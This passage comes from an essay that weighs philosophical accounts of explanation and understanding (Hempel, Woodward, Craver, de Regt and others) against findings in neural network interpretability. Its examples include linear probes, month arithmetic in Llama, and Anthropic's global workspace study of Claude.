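| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (found in 1801) | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Uranus (found in 1781) | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune (found in 1846) | 38.8 | 30.1 |

By 1801, Titius's rule for the planets' distances from the sun had correctly predicted the distances of two bodies that were unknown when he published it. Judged by predictions alone, it deserved at least as much trust as Balmer's formula did in 1885. But astronomers then found Neptune far from where the rule put it, and no explanation of the rule has won acceptance. In 1998, Wayne Hayes and Scott Tremaine generated random planetary systems, requiring only that neighbouring planets not be too close together. These systems fitted rules of this kind about as well as our solar system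 does. The rule's fit may therefore reflect little more than a minimum spacing between planets. Similarly, a probe may succeed because of information that any random network preserves.

### Regularities in training

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect histories like Balmer's to repeat in the study of neural networks. They point out that scientists found the laws of Kepler, Boyle, Ohm and many others as bare regularities and understood them only later.

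Simon and colleagues' leading example is neural scaling laws. As developers increase a model's size, training data or computing budget, its error on new data falls as a power law. With an exponent of 0.1, for instance, every tenfold increase would multiply the error by about 0.79, regardless of the starting point. Researchers have proposed several explanations, most of them based on some structure in the data, but nobody knows why the curve is a power law or what determines its exponent. Simon and colleagues consider the decisive test of an explanation to be whether it can predict the exponents in advance. Bohr's calculation of Balmer's constant was a test of this kind.

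Researchers have partly explained another regularity. In gradient descent, the simplest form of training, each step moves the weights downhill on the error surface by the slope times a learning rate, η. The surface's sharpness, which is its greatest curvature, typically rises during training to about 2/η and then stays close to that value.

To see where 2/η comes from, suppose that the error along one direction is ½sx², where s is the curvature and x is the distance from the lowest point. The slope is sx, so one step changes x to x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x. If the learning rate η is 0.01, then 2/η is 200. With a curvature of 150, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so the weights overshoot the lowest point but get closer to it. With a curvature of 250, each step multiplies x by −1.5, so the weights swing further away every time. On a real error surface, which is more complicated than ½sx², these growing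 swings push the weights towards flatter regions, and the sharpness falls again. But Simon and colleagues report that nobody has a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises in realistic networks.

In all these cases, we assume that we can recognise an explanation. Philosophers have disagreed about how to do this since the 1940s.

### Deriving it from laws

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that to explain an event is to deduce it from true statements, including at least one general law that the deduction needs. One can check such an explanation line by line. The same deduction, made before the event, would have predicted it. Much of physics has this form, including Bohr's calculation for the red line in hydrogen's spectrum.

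A deduction can meet Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions without explaining its conclusion. When the sun is 30° above the horizon, a flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow 17.3 metres long. We can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this explains why the shadow is that long. We can also deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, the angle and the same fact about light. This second deduction meets the conditions equally well, but nobody thinks that a pole is 10 metres high because of its shadow.

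Hempel and Oppenheim's account also has difficulty explaining laws, as opposed to single events, and this matters most for Balmer. They pointed out that one can deduce Kepler's laws from a statement that combines them with Boyle's law, but that this explains nothing. They could not say in general what distinguishes such deductions from explanatory ones, and restricted their formal definition of explanation to particular events.

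### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward's account in *Making Things Happen* (2003) handles the flagpole case. For Woodward, an explanation tells us what would have happened if things had been different, using relations that continue to hold when someone intervenes. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its end doesn't change the pole's height.

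On this account, Balmer lacked a physical interpretation of m. In 1885, m was a number that made his formula fit, so nobody could ask what would happen if it changed in a particular atom. In Bohr's model, m is the orbit the electron starts from, so one can ask what would happen if the electron started from a different orbit or the nucleus had a different charge. A probe's direction is often like Balmer's m in that it fits the data, but nobody knows what changing it would do until someone intervenes on it.

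Critics find Woodward's standard too easy to meet. Someone who knows only that pressing the accelerator makes a car go faster can say what would have happened if the driver hadn't pressed it. Most people would say that this explains why the car sped up but leaves nearly everything about the car unexplained. Woodward can answer that explanations vary in depth, and that a deeper one covers a wider range of changes, such as an empty tank or a broken cable. This answer seems good but incomplete. Covering the wider range usually depends on knowing the parts, so some philosophers require that knowledge for an explanation.

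### Parts and what they do

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver argues that explaining what a system does requires describing its parts, their activities and how they are organised. His best-known case is the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. Its equations predicted the shape and speed of an impulse very accurately. Some of the equations describe how easily sodium and potassium pass through the cell's membrane as the voltage changes. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the form of these equations to fit their data, and warned that the fit was no evidence for any particular picture of the membrane. Craver argues that this part of the model described the membrane's behaviour without explaining it. Biologists could explain it once they had discovered ion channels, proteins that open and close as the voltage changes.

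In 2011, David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a requirement for explanatory models in neuroscience. The variables in a model must correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts. The model can still leave out much of the mechanism. One model that fails this requirement describes people wagging their two index fingers from side to side in parallel, both to the left and then both to the right. As they speed up, the fingers suddenly switch to a mirror-image pattern, both moving inwards and then both outwards. A single equation predicts the switch, but none of its variables refers to anything in the brain or the muscles, so Kaplan and Craver deny that it explains the switch.

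Read strictly, the requirement counts against Bohr's model too. Physicists concluded in the 1920s that electrons don't travel in orbits, so the model's energy levels map onto the atom but its orbits don't. One could say the model explained the spectral lines to the extent that it got the levels right, but that would mean a model can explain something while being badly wrong about how the parts move.

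### Explanations that leave the mechanism out

Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that neuroscientists often have good explanations that don't describe a mechanism. Her main example is normalisation, in which a neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of its neighbours. Researchers have found the same formula in the visual system of primates and the olfactory system of fruit flies, and different biological mechanisms seem to carry it out. Chirimuuta uses efficient coding to explain why so many systems normalise. Neighbouring neurons tend to respond to the same things, and the division removes some of the repetition. This explanation answers Woodward's kind of question, since normalisation would remove little repetition if neighbours responded independently, but it includes no parts beyond the neurons in the formula.

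Robert Batterman and Collin Rice made a more radical case in 2014 with a toy model of a fluid. Its particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid according to a few simple rules, and their average movement reproduces the flow of real water, which has no such grid. Batterman and Rice argue that the explanation for the flow is a mathematical demonstration that most of a fluid's details don't affect how it flows. Systems that share a few properties, such as conserving momentum, will flow alike whatever they consist of.

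Simon and colleagues hope for something similar in deep learning. Networks with different designs often reach similar solutions, so the researchers suspect there is a simple explanation that depends only on what the networks have in common. They compare this to the renormalisation group, the physics technique that Batterman and Rice rely on, which shows how most details stop mattering as one describes a system at larger and larger scales.

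Marc Lange replied to Batterman and Rice with a version of the flagpole problem. If the water and the grid belong to the same class, their resemblance is symmetric, so it can't by itself explain why the water flows as it does. The explanation must come from the properties they share, and defenders of mechanisms can reply that conserving momentum is a fact about how the particles interact. The disagreement is then partly about how much detail a description needs to count as describing a mechanism.

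### Three statements about the months

These accounts differ on which findings about months in language models count as explanations. The first finding is that a linear probe can read the month from the activation at its token. The second is that the embeddings of the months form a circle if how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. The third is that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding 8 and 6 on circles suited to decimal numbers, then converting 14 into February.

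| Account | A probe reads the month | Symmetry yields a circle | The model adds in base ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction from laws | Has the form, but runs backwards | Explains the circle in word embeddings | Incomplete, because nobody can yet deduce "February" from 14 |
| What would have happened otherwise | Explains nothing about the answer | Explains the circle | Explains the answer |
| Mechanisms | No | Not an account of the network's parts | Yes, with a gap |
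| Explanations without mechanisms | No | Explains the circle if the model's details don't matter | Explains one model |

Taken alone, the probe's result explains the least. We can deduce from the probe's weights and an activation that the prompt said "August", but this doesn't explain why the prompt said it, because the word produced the activation, as the flagpole produces its shadow. The probe does indicate how the activation would have differed if the prompt had named another month, so it could help explain the activation. It doesn't show what the model then does with the activation, and GPT-2 has the circle but can't do the arithmetic.

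The probe's result can still help explain the network. In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond argues that calling something a representation helps scientists find and describe models of its causal structure. One example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device of bronze gears that calculated the positions of heavenly bodies. Researchers describe one of its parts, a pin that slides in a slot, as representing the irregular motion of the Moon. This tells them which mathematical function the part should compute, and they can check whether it does. They don't need to settle whether the device "really" represents the Moon. A probe can likewise suggest hypotheses, and the explanation comes from testing them. For example, once researchers know that an activation varies with the month, they can test whether later layers use it as a position on a circle or as a number,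 such as 8 for August.

The accounts differ most over the statement about symmetry. It fits Hempel and Oppenheim's pattern better than either of the others, because one can deduce the circle from a theorem. One can also use it to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, such as where January would lie if it often occurred together with July. And the predicted shape doesn't depend on how any particular network works, as Batterman and Rice would want. But a defender of mechanisms will point out that the statement doesn't describe what the network's components do.

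Much of this disagreement disappears because the two statements are meant to explain different things. The symmetry is meant to help explain why there is a circle, and the addition why the model answers "February". Craver distinguishes explaining something by its past causes from explaining it by its parts, and the statistics of the training text are a past cause. He could accept the symmetry as the start of a causal history and still ask for the steps between the text and the finished weights.

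For very simple networks, theorists can supply some of those steps. Simon and colleagues describe 2014 work by Andrew Saxe and others showing that a network without nonlinear operations learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. If embeddings of the months formed this way, the waves with one cycle a year would appear before the weaker ones with two, so the circle would form first and bend into a saddle later. Researchers could look for this order in copies of a model saved during training.

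No account of explanation closes the gap between word embeddings and language models. On Hempel and Oppenheim's account, the deduction lacks a premise about transformers. Batterman and Rice would ask us to show that the transformer's details don't matter, and nobody has done that.

On all the accounts, the statement about base ten is at least part of an explanation. Researchers changed the number the model was adding and saw the expected change in its answers, and they identified neurons that perform much of the computation. Craver would call the result a mechanism sketch, his term for a description with a part still missing. Here the missing part is how the model converts 14 into February. The result also doesn't explain why Llama adds this way. Llama may be reusing a method it learned for ordinary sums, but that would be a formation explanation and would need evidence from training.

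### How interpretability researchers draw the line

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, side largely with the mechanists. They propose that an explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability only if it is

- model-level: about the neural network itself, and not about a larger system with prompts, tools or several models,
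- ontic: about things that really exist in the network, and not convenient fictions,
- causal-mechanistic: a continuous chain of causes from input to output, with no unexplained gaps, and
- falsifiable.

They contrast such explanations with three other kinds. A statistical explanation requires only that X change the probability of Y, as hot weather changes the probability of ice cream sales. A probe finds a relation of this kind. A nomological explanation appeals to general laws, as in Hempel and Oppenheim's account. The third kind refers to a purpose, as when someone says the heart is there to pump blood.

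The definition also specifies what it means for an explanation to fit a model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it predicts the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. For example, an explanation in which a clock hand moves from August to February is behaviourally faithful to Llama whenever Llama answers correctly, but it isn't explanatorily faithful if Llama computes 14 as an intermediate step.

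Checking this is harder than the definition suggests, because someone has to decide which activations count as the number 14. If that mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that almost any algorithm will match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that a model has a single ideal explanation for the others to match. This view is hard to reconcile with the exclusive-or networks that several algorithms fitted perfectly.

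The requirement that an explanation be ontic excludes some good work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example is a 2023 study by Vikrant Varma and colleagues of "grokking", in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to solve new ones. Varma and colleagues proposed that the general solution is more efficient, because it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Training penalised large weights, so the general solution eventually replaced memorisation. They predicted that a network that had already generalised would return to memorising if trained further on few enough examples, and their experiments confirmed this. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, this explanation isn't ontic, because it rests on a hypothetical measure of efficiency. They mean that such work belongs to another kind of research, not that it is worthless. But the example shows that an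 explanation can fall outside their definition and still make risky predictions that prove correct.

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, put more weight on how researchers arrive at an explanation than on its type. They want to know a network's functional organisation, that is, which components matter and how they work together. To find it, they recommend three activities from the life sciences. Researchers break a behaviour down into simpler functions (decomposition), assign each function to a part of the system (localisation), and then try to rebuild the behaviour from the parts (recomposition).

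Their example is a study by Chris Olah's group of how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves. The group sorted neurons in the first five layers into families according to what they responded to, then traced the connections back from the curve detectors. Simple edge filters combined into detectors of short lines, which combined into detectors of longer lines and curves. To test the rival hypothesis that the neurons recognised a few familiar curved objects, the researchers used artificial images and found that the neurons responded to curves of any colour, whether or not the shape was filled in. One of the researchers then set the weights of a small network by hand according to the proposed algorithm, and this network responded to images much as the original did. The original circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its algorithm takes only a few sentences to describe.

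Recomposition is a severe test because it exposes whatever the explanation leaves out. Researchers don't currently know enough to build Llama's calendar arithmetic by hand, because they would have to invent the step from 14 to February.

Kästner and Crook also describe a mistake that a regularity alone would not have explained. The image model CLIP identified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label with the word "phone" on it. A method that highlights the important parts of a picture would highlight the label, but wouldn't show why CLIP relied on it. Researchers could explain the mistake, and expect similar ones with other labels, after they found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This is a good argument for looking inside a model, though Woodward would add that the neurons explain the mistake only if changing their activity changes CLIP's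 answer.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) divides the field differently, into semantic interpretation, which studies what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which studies what it computes with its representations. The probe for months belongs to semantic interpretation, and the addition in base ten belongs to algorithmic interpretation. The symmetry of co-occurrence belongs to neither, because the paper classifies research on trained networks and treats the learning process separately.

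Simon and colleagues observe that mechanistic interpretability has mostly described the mechanisms that networks have learned, and that much work remains on how and why these form. They want to make that work a science of its own, which they call learning mechanics. They compare interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics. They also hope that learning mechanics will help explain learned mechanisms as evolution helps explain biological structures, which often make sense only in light of their history.

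Proponents of learning mechanics expect it and interpretability research to benefit each other. Interpretability researchers find phenomena worth explaining, such as the circles of months, and theorists can test the assumptions interpretability relies on, such as the assumption that features correspond to directions. But learning mechanics aims to describe averages over many weights and training examples, and its proponents expect it to fail in some small or specially constructed cases. Such a theory might explain the circle in most language models, but it probably couldn't identify which 28 neurons do the adding in one of them.

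### Does the architecture explain why linear probes work?

Researchers have also proposed a formation explanation for a much broader regularity, the success of linear probes. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* traces it to the design of transformers. Attention copies information between tokens by multiplying activations by a matrix. At the end, another matrix, the unembedding, turns the last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Both steps are linear. The paper's main theorem states that any feature the model communicates through such a step must lie in a fixed subspace, whatever the context. For the unembedding, the argument goes as follows:

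1. Call a feature "communicable" if some weighted sum of the token scores depends only on the feature's value, in every context.
2. Each token score is itself a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. The sum in step 1 is therefore the activation's projection on some fixed direction w, up to scale.
3. Two activations with the same value of the feature have the same projection on w, so they can differ only at right angles to it.
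4. The part of the activation that carries the feature therefore lies in a subspace that w determines.

The first step assumes that the feature can be read linearly, which is what needed explaining. The assumption also has little to do with what the model outputs. Llama-3.1-8B computes scores for about 128,000 tokens from activations with 4,096 dimensions. Because there are so many more scores than dimensions, some weighted sum of the scores will match almost any direction. Any linear probe that works perfectly therefore satisfies the assumption, even if the model never uses the information.

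The fourth step is weaker than it looks because the proof wrongly describes a division as unique. It divides each activation into a part that carries the feature and a remainder at right angles to w. Suppose that w is (1, 0) and the activation is (2, 5). We can divide the activation into (2, 0) and (0, 5), or into (2, 1) and (0, 4), and both divisions satisfy the conditions in the proof. The division is unique if we require the first part to lie along w, but then the theorem only gives us the direction we started with.

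The months show how little the theorem predicts about shape. The paper argues that a feature with K values needs at most K − 1 dimensions, which would be 11 for the months. Part of its argument is that points can't be linearly separable if one of them lies in the flat space that passes through the others. The circle of months is a counterexample, because all twelve lie in one plane, yet a straight line can separate any month from the other eleven. The limit of 11 is still correct, because twelve points span at most 11 dimensions once we subtract their average. But the limit doesn't imply two dimensions, a circle or calendar order, all of which the co-occurrence theory predicts.

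According to a second theorem, a word's own activation points along the direction of its feature, so the activation for "France" would give the direction that represents France in other sentences. This can't be exactly right, because "France" also expresses being a country and being in Europe, and one activation can't point in several directions at once. The paper partly addresses this by subtracting the average activation for all the country names. In Llama 3 8B, the resulting directions matched descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" to the correct country out of five 83% of the time. That figure comes from the best of the model's 1,024 attention heads, so it is probably somewhat inflated, but it is far above the 20% expected from guessing.

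The strongest evidence for the architectural explanation is an experiment on a two-layer transformer trained to divide numbers in modular arithmetic. The researchers replaced its linear output step with a small nonlinear network. The modified transformer still got about 95% of new problems right, but a linear probe on its activations got only about 20% right, and the numbers didn't form a circle. This answers Woodward's kind of question by showing that, with a different readout, a network can solve the task without making the answer linearly decodable.

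The explanation is most convincing for the last layer, where a linear output step forces the network to make its answer linearly readable. But Alain and Bengio were surprised by the intermediate layers, which pass activations to components that include nonlinear steps. The paper that presents the theorem acknowledges that it may not apply to features that work through such steps. The output step also can't fully explain the circles, because with some random starting weights, the network with the nonlinear output still formed one, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs.

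## When does knowing a regularity count as understanding the network?

An explanation can be correct without anybody understanding it. In principle, one could explain why Llama-3.1-8B answers "February" by writing out every multiplication and addition between the question and the answer. The list would be correct, but it would have billions of steps, and its readers would still not know how the model works with months.

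Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that such a list is still an explanation. They examine four accounts of explanation, including deduction from laws and the description of mechanisms, and find that none limits how complex an explanation can be. If someone replaces one law in a deduction with a hundred smaller laws that together imply it, the deduction is still valid but harder to follow. On this view, neural networks are already explainable, and interpreting a network means turning one explanation of it into another that people understand better. As Erasmus and colleagues report, the philosopher Andrés Páez thinks instead that traditional explanations of opaque systems are impossible, but that people can come to understand these systems by other means, such as simpler interpretive models.

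Both positions distinguish the content of an account from a person's ability to grasp and use it. A finding that fails as an explanation might therefore still help someone understand a network.

### What someone with only a probe understands

Suppose all a researcher knows about the review classifier is that a linear probe on its sixth layer predicts the sentiment of unseen reviews with 94% accuracy. The result has held up under every control she could think of, but she has never changed an activation. Does she understand why the classifier recommends the reviews it does?

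Michael Strevens would say no, because he holds in "No Understanding without Explanation" (2013) that understanding a phenomenon means grasping a correct explanation of it. A correct explanation of the verdicts would have to cite things that make a difference to them, and the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the sentiment direction does. She does at least understand why the probe scored one review higher than another, because she can see its weights.

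Peter Lipton's "Understanding without Explanation" (2009) sets a looser standard. Lipton identifies understanding with the kinds of knowledge that explanations normally provide, such as knowledge of causes or of what is possible, and argues that people can also get this knowledge in other ways. Someone who watches a mechanical model of the solar system may see why Mars sometimes appears to move backwards, even if she can't put it into words. The researcher might gain something similar by editing reviews for a few weeks while watching both the probe and the verdict. But the mechanical model's arms move as the planets do, whereas nobody has shown that the probe's reading corresponds to a step towards the verdict. She might have learned only how texts affect the two numbers. There is a stronger case that she knows what is possible, namely that the later layers could base the verdict on sentiment,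 because the information reaches them in a form that is easy to read.

In work with Dennis Dieks (2005) and in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), Henk de Regt argues that scientists need an intelligible theory to understand a phenomenon. A theory is intelligible to them if they have the skill to recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, anyone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

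The researcher can predict without calculation that adding insults to a review will lower the probe's reading, but she could have guessed this from the label "sentiment" before fitting the probe. She also doesn't know how changing the sixth layer would affect the verdict. By contrast, someone who knows that Llama adds 8 and 6 and then converts 14 into a month can see at once that questions running past December involve an extra step and may go wrong more often.

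Kareem Khalifa says in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017) that understanding comes in degrees. On his account, a person minimally understands why something happens if she has an approximately true belief about what explains it. Her understanding improves as she learns more of the correct explanations and how they are related, and as her belief rests more on scientific comparison of rival explanations.

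Oddly, this means that the researcher with the probe has minimal understanding if she assumes that the classifier relies on the sentiment direction and happens to be right, but none if she cautiously withholds judgement. Her lucky guess gives her little understanding, though, because she has not compared it with any alternative, and a cautious colleague who ran a well-controlled ablation would soon understand more. A graded account otherwise suits interpretability well, since most of the field's findings are partial. Discovering that Llama adds in base ten counts as some understanding, and discovering how the model gets from 14 to February counts as more.

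### Opacity and missing evidence

In "Understanding from Machine Learning Models" (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that understanding something through a model is limited by a lack of evidence connecting the model to its target, which she calls link uncertainty. She disputes the intuitive view that we must know how a model works internally to understand anything through it.

Two of her examples are deep networks that are both opaque. The first classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Doctors already have good evidence that the appearance of a lesion is related to whether it is cancerous, so the network can add to their understanding of that relation. The second, from 2018, predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and its creators connected its success with a theory about hormones before birth. There was much less evidence for this link, since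 the photographs could also differ in grooming or in how people chose to present themselves. A full description of the second network's weights wouldn't tell us what hormones do. (Sullivan does not defend total ignorance of a model. Scientists need to know something about it at a general level, such as how its developers trained it.)

In these cases the network is a tool for studying skin or faces, whereas interpretability researchers study the network itself, using a probe or a proposed algorithm as the tool. Part of Sullivan's argument still applies. A linear probe is about as transparent as a model can be, with one weight per neuron, but it gives little understanding of the network until someone connects it to the later computation. Klein could inspect every weight of the probes for restaurant service, but they still responded to the food. Interpretability researchers can reduce link uncertainty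 more easily than doctors can, because they can intervene on any activation.

A doctor can ignore a classifier's layers because her question is about skin, but someone who asks how the classifier produces its output is asking about the layers. Sullivan's argument therefore does not support the idea that a reliable probe is enough for understanding a network. How much detail someone can ignore depends on the question. To understand why Llama makes more mistakes when a sum goes past December, a researcher needs to know that it converts the sum into a month, but not which 28 neurons do much of the adding. To repair the addition, the researcher would need to know the neurons too.

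### Explanations as surrogate models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* develops the thought that the right explanation depends on the question. Its authors side with pragmatist philosophers, who see explanations as models that help people predict and control things. They treat an explanation of a network as a surrogate model, a simpler model that can answer questions about the network in its place. To say what would count as a good one, researchers have to choose

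- the questions, and how much weight each of them gets,
- the kinds of explanation they will consider, such as linear probes or circuits, and
- a measure D of how far an answer is from the truth.

The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = weighted average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

In one version of the review classifier, sentiment counts as direct evidence, and in the other it sets the weight of complaints. Suppose that the first version is the network, and let D be 1 for a wrong prediction of the network's verdict and 0 for a right one. If every question is about reviews with one complaint, both versions' formulas are surrogates with an error of 0. Now suppose that a tenth of the questions are about what happens when someone patches sentiment from 2 to −3 in a review without complaints. The network's verdict changes, but the second formula predicts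 that it won't, so its error rises to 0.1, while the first formula's stays at 0.

The task was not identifiable with the original questions. When a network has several routes to the same output, the paper's main remedy is to add questions about interventions. It recommends considering fewer kinds of explanation when many predictive models fit the same data.

A probe's accuracy is a special case of this measure, in which every question is about which label goes with an activation. The researcher with the probe has a good surrogate for answering those questions, but no surrogate for answering questions about the verdict. Once the questions, the permitted explanations and the measure of error are fixed, which surrogate is best doesn't depend on the researcher's preferences.

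Researchers could choose questions that favour their preferred explanation. The framework requires only that they report the choice, so readers have to judge whether the questions were worth asking. Removing questions doesn't help to single out one explanation, because any explanation that answered all of them perfectly will still answer the rest perfectly, and other explanations may then do so too.

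A surrogate can also have a low error without helping us understand the network. An exact copy would have an error of 0 and be just as hard to understand as the original. The authors recognise this and point to evidence that people can mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting parts. They suggest taking this limit into account when designing the permitted explanations, but their framework excludes studies of what people actually understand. L evaluates the surrogate, whereas de Regt's criterion concerns the person using it. To test both, one could ask researchers to predict the network's behaviour from the surrogate without a computer, and measure how accurate they are.

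### Is there an explanation in the network to find?

Realists think interpretability should discover an explanation that already exists in the network. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that a network which has learned to generalise contains structures that compress information about the world. They regard these structures as implicit explanations of the network's behaviour, which a good explanation uncovers. A realist would find a surrogate useful if it got every answer right by different steps, but would still consider it a mistaken explanation of the network.

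*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that a realist needs identifiability too, because nobody can recover the true algorithm unless the evidence singles it out. This seems right. When the evidence does single out one algorithm, realists and pragmatists have little to disagree about in practice. When it doesn't, the realist will say that the true algorithm hasn't been identified yet, while the pragmatist will report all the equally good explanations as the result.

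Ayonrinde and Jaburi want better grounds for choosing. They mention two published explanations of how networks solve the same algorithmic task, each of which appeared valid although they contradicted each other. To compare such rivals, they draw on several traditions in the philosophy of science for a list of explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These are the main ones:

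| Virtue | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The known data are probable if the explanation is true |
| Precision | It makes definite predictions that rule out other outcomes |
| Co-explanation | It accounts for observations together better than one at a time |
| Consistency | It contains no contradictions |
| Simplicity | It has few entities, a short description or a short program |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts data that nobody had when they proposed it |
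| Falsifiability | It yields predictions that a test could refute |
| Being hard to vary | Small changes to it don't pay for themselves |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles about networks |

Several of these have mathematical definitions. Co-explanation is the logarithm of

P(all the observations | E) / product of P(each observation | E).

Suppose explanation E gives a 50% chance that removing a direction will flip the verdicts on film reviews and a 50% chance that it will flip those on restaurant reviews, but implies that it will flip both or neither. If it flips both, the ratio of the joint probability to the product of the separate probabilities is 0.5/0.25 = 2, which is one bit of co-explanation. An explanation that treated the two results as independent would get zero bits.

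An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit increases its log accuracy minus its complexity, both measured in bits. Suppose adding "except in hotel reviews" to an explanation of the classifier takes 10 bits. If the exception improves the fit by 4 bits, it isn't worth adding. If it improves the fit by 15 bits, the original explanation was missing something.

The statement that a probe can read sentiment from the sixth layer is accurate, simple and easy to falsify, but it is less fruitful because it doesn't predict the effect of any intervention. Assessing the statement on each of these criteria is more informative here than only judging whether the probe explains anything, since it also shows what further evidence would help.

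Preferring simpler explanations won't settle every case. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many incompatible circuits can remain after researchers have selected for both faithfulness and small size. In one of its examples, two minimal explanations are exact mirror images, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either. An explanation that is likely to be true may also be hard for people to follow. A short program can be very hard to read, so the explanation that takes the fewest bits may be a poor one for understanding.

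### Does "global workspace" explain anything?

In a play by Molière, a medical student explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". His answer names the regularity but doesn't help us predict anything new. Researchers can make the same mistake when they name a pattern in a network's activations and treat the name as an explanation.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by the AI company Anthropic in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues called such a pattern a "global workspace", an unusually ambitious name taken from a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once without our noticing them. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to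 the other processes. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), contrasts the brain's unnoticed adjustments of posture with deliberately planning where to shop. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have subjective experiences.

Gurnee and colleagues built the Jacobian lens to look for a workspace in Anthropic's Claude models. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the activation would change the final layer's activations at the same token and all later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts and multiplied it by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores. This gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Pushing an activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" immediately or later. Unlike a probe, the lens requires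 no labels. An activation's J-space component is the part that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can reconstruct.

They reported three structural signatures of a workspace, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- Meaningful content appears only in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Later layers mostly represent the next word.
- Capacity is limited. Typically about 25 directions are active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variance in activations. While the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words so far were present at any time.
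- The next layer's MLP amplifies these directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, and a small group of attention heads copies them between tokens especially well.

The interventions revealed more about what the directions do. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider without outputting the word. When the researchers swapped the "spider" value for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer on 70% of 50 similar questions in Sonnet 4.5.

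Gurnee and colleagues also built difference-in-means probes for the unspoken steps and split each probe's direction into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance and changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. The remainder did so in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when they held the relevant J-space values fixed. Most of each probe's direction therefore had little effect of its own on the answer.

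Some tasks didn't depend on the J-space. While the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in both kinds of task, so its presence didn't show whether the model was using it.

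### What the name adds

These results would be just as interesting if the paper had called its directions "words the model might say". Patrick Butlin and three co-authors make distinctions that help clarify what the term "workspace" adds. Their response appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection that Anthropic invited. They distinguish three things a model might have: a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with, a privileged stream in which these representations also share mechanisms and influence one another, and a full workspace, which broadcasts to specialised modules. They find strong evidence for the set, suggestive evidence for the stream, and less for the full workspace.

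| Prediction | Result | Which claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an unspoken step changes the answer | Yes, on 70% of questions in Sonnet 4.5 | Privileged set |
| New contents displace old ones | Animal words largely disappear soon after a list switches to colours | Stream |
| Ambiguous inputs settle on one interpretation | Yes, from about the layer where the workspace begins | Stream or workspace |
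| Specialised modules exchange information through it | Not shown | Workspace |

The third prediction draws most on the theory. According to the theory, information enters the brain's workspace in an abrupt, all-or-nothing process called ignition. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, saw no demonstration of ignition in an early draft of the paper and suggested an experiment with stimuli of graded strength. The paper now includes a related test, in which the researchers blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed near one country and then switched sharply to the other.

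This is a good example of what de Regt means by intelligibility, since people who knew the theory could see what to expect without calculating anything. It is weaker evidence for a workspace in particular because, as Gurnee and colleagues note, earlier work had already found sharp boundaries in middle layers when researchers blended inputs.

Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a test based on trace conditioning, in which an animal has to connect two events separated by a delay. In a version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with distracting words in between. According to their commentary, preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space impairs the model's prediction when the gap is long but not when the two words are adjacent.

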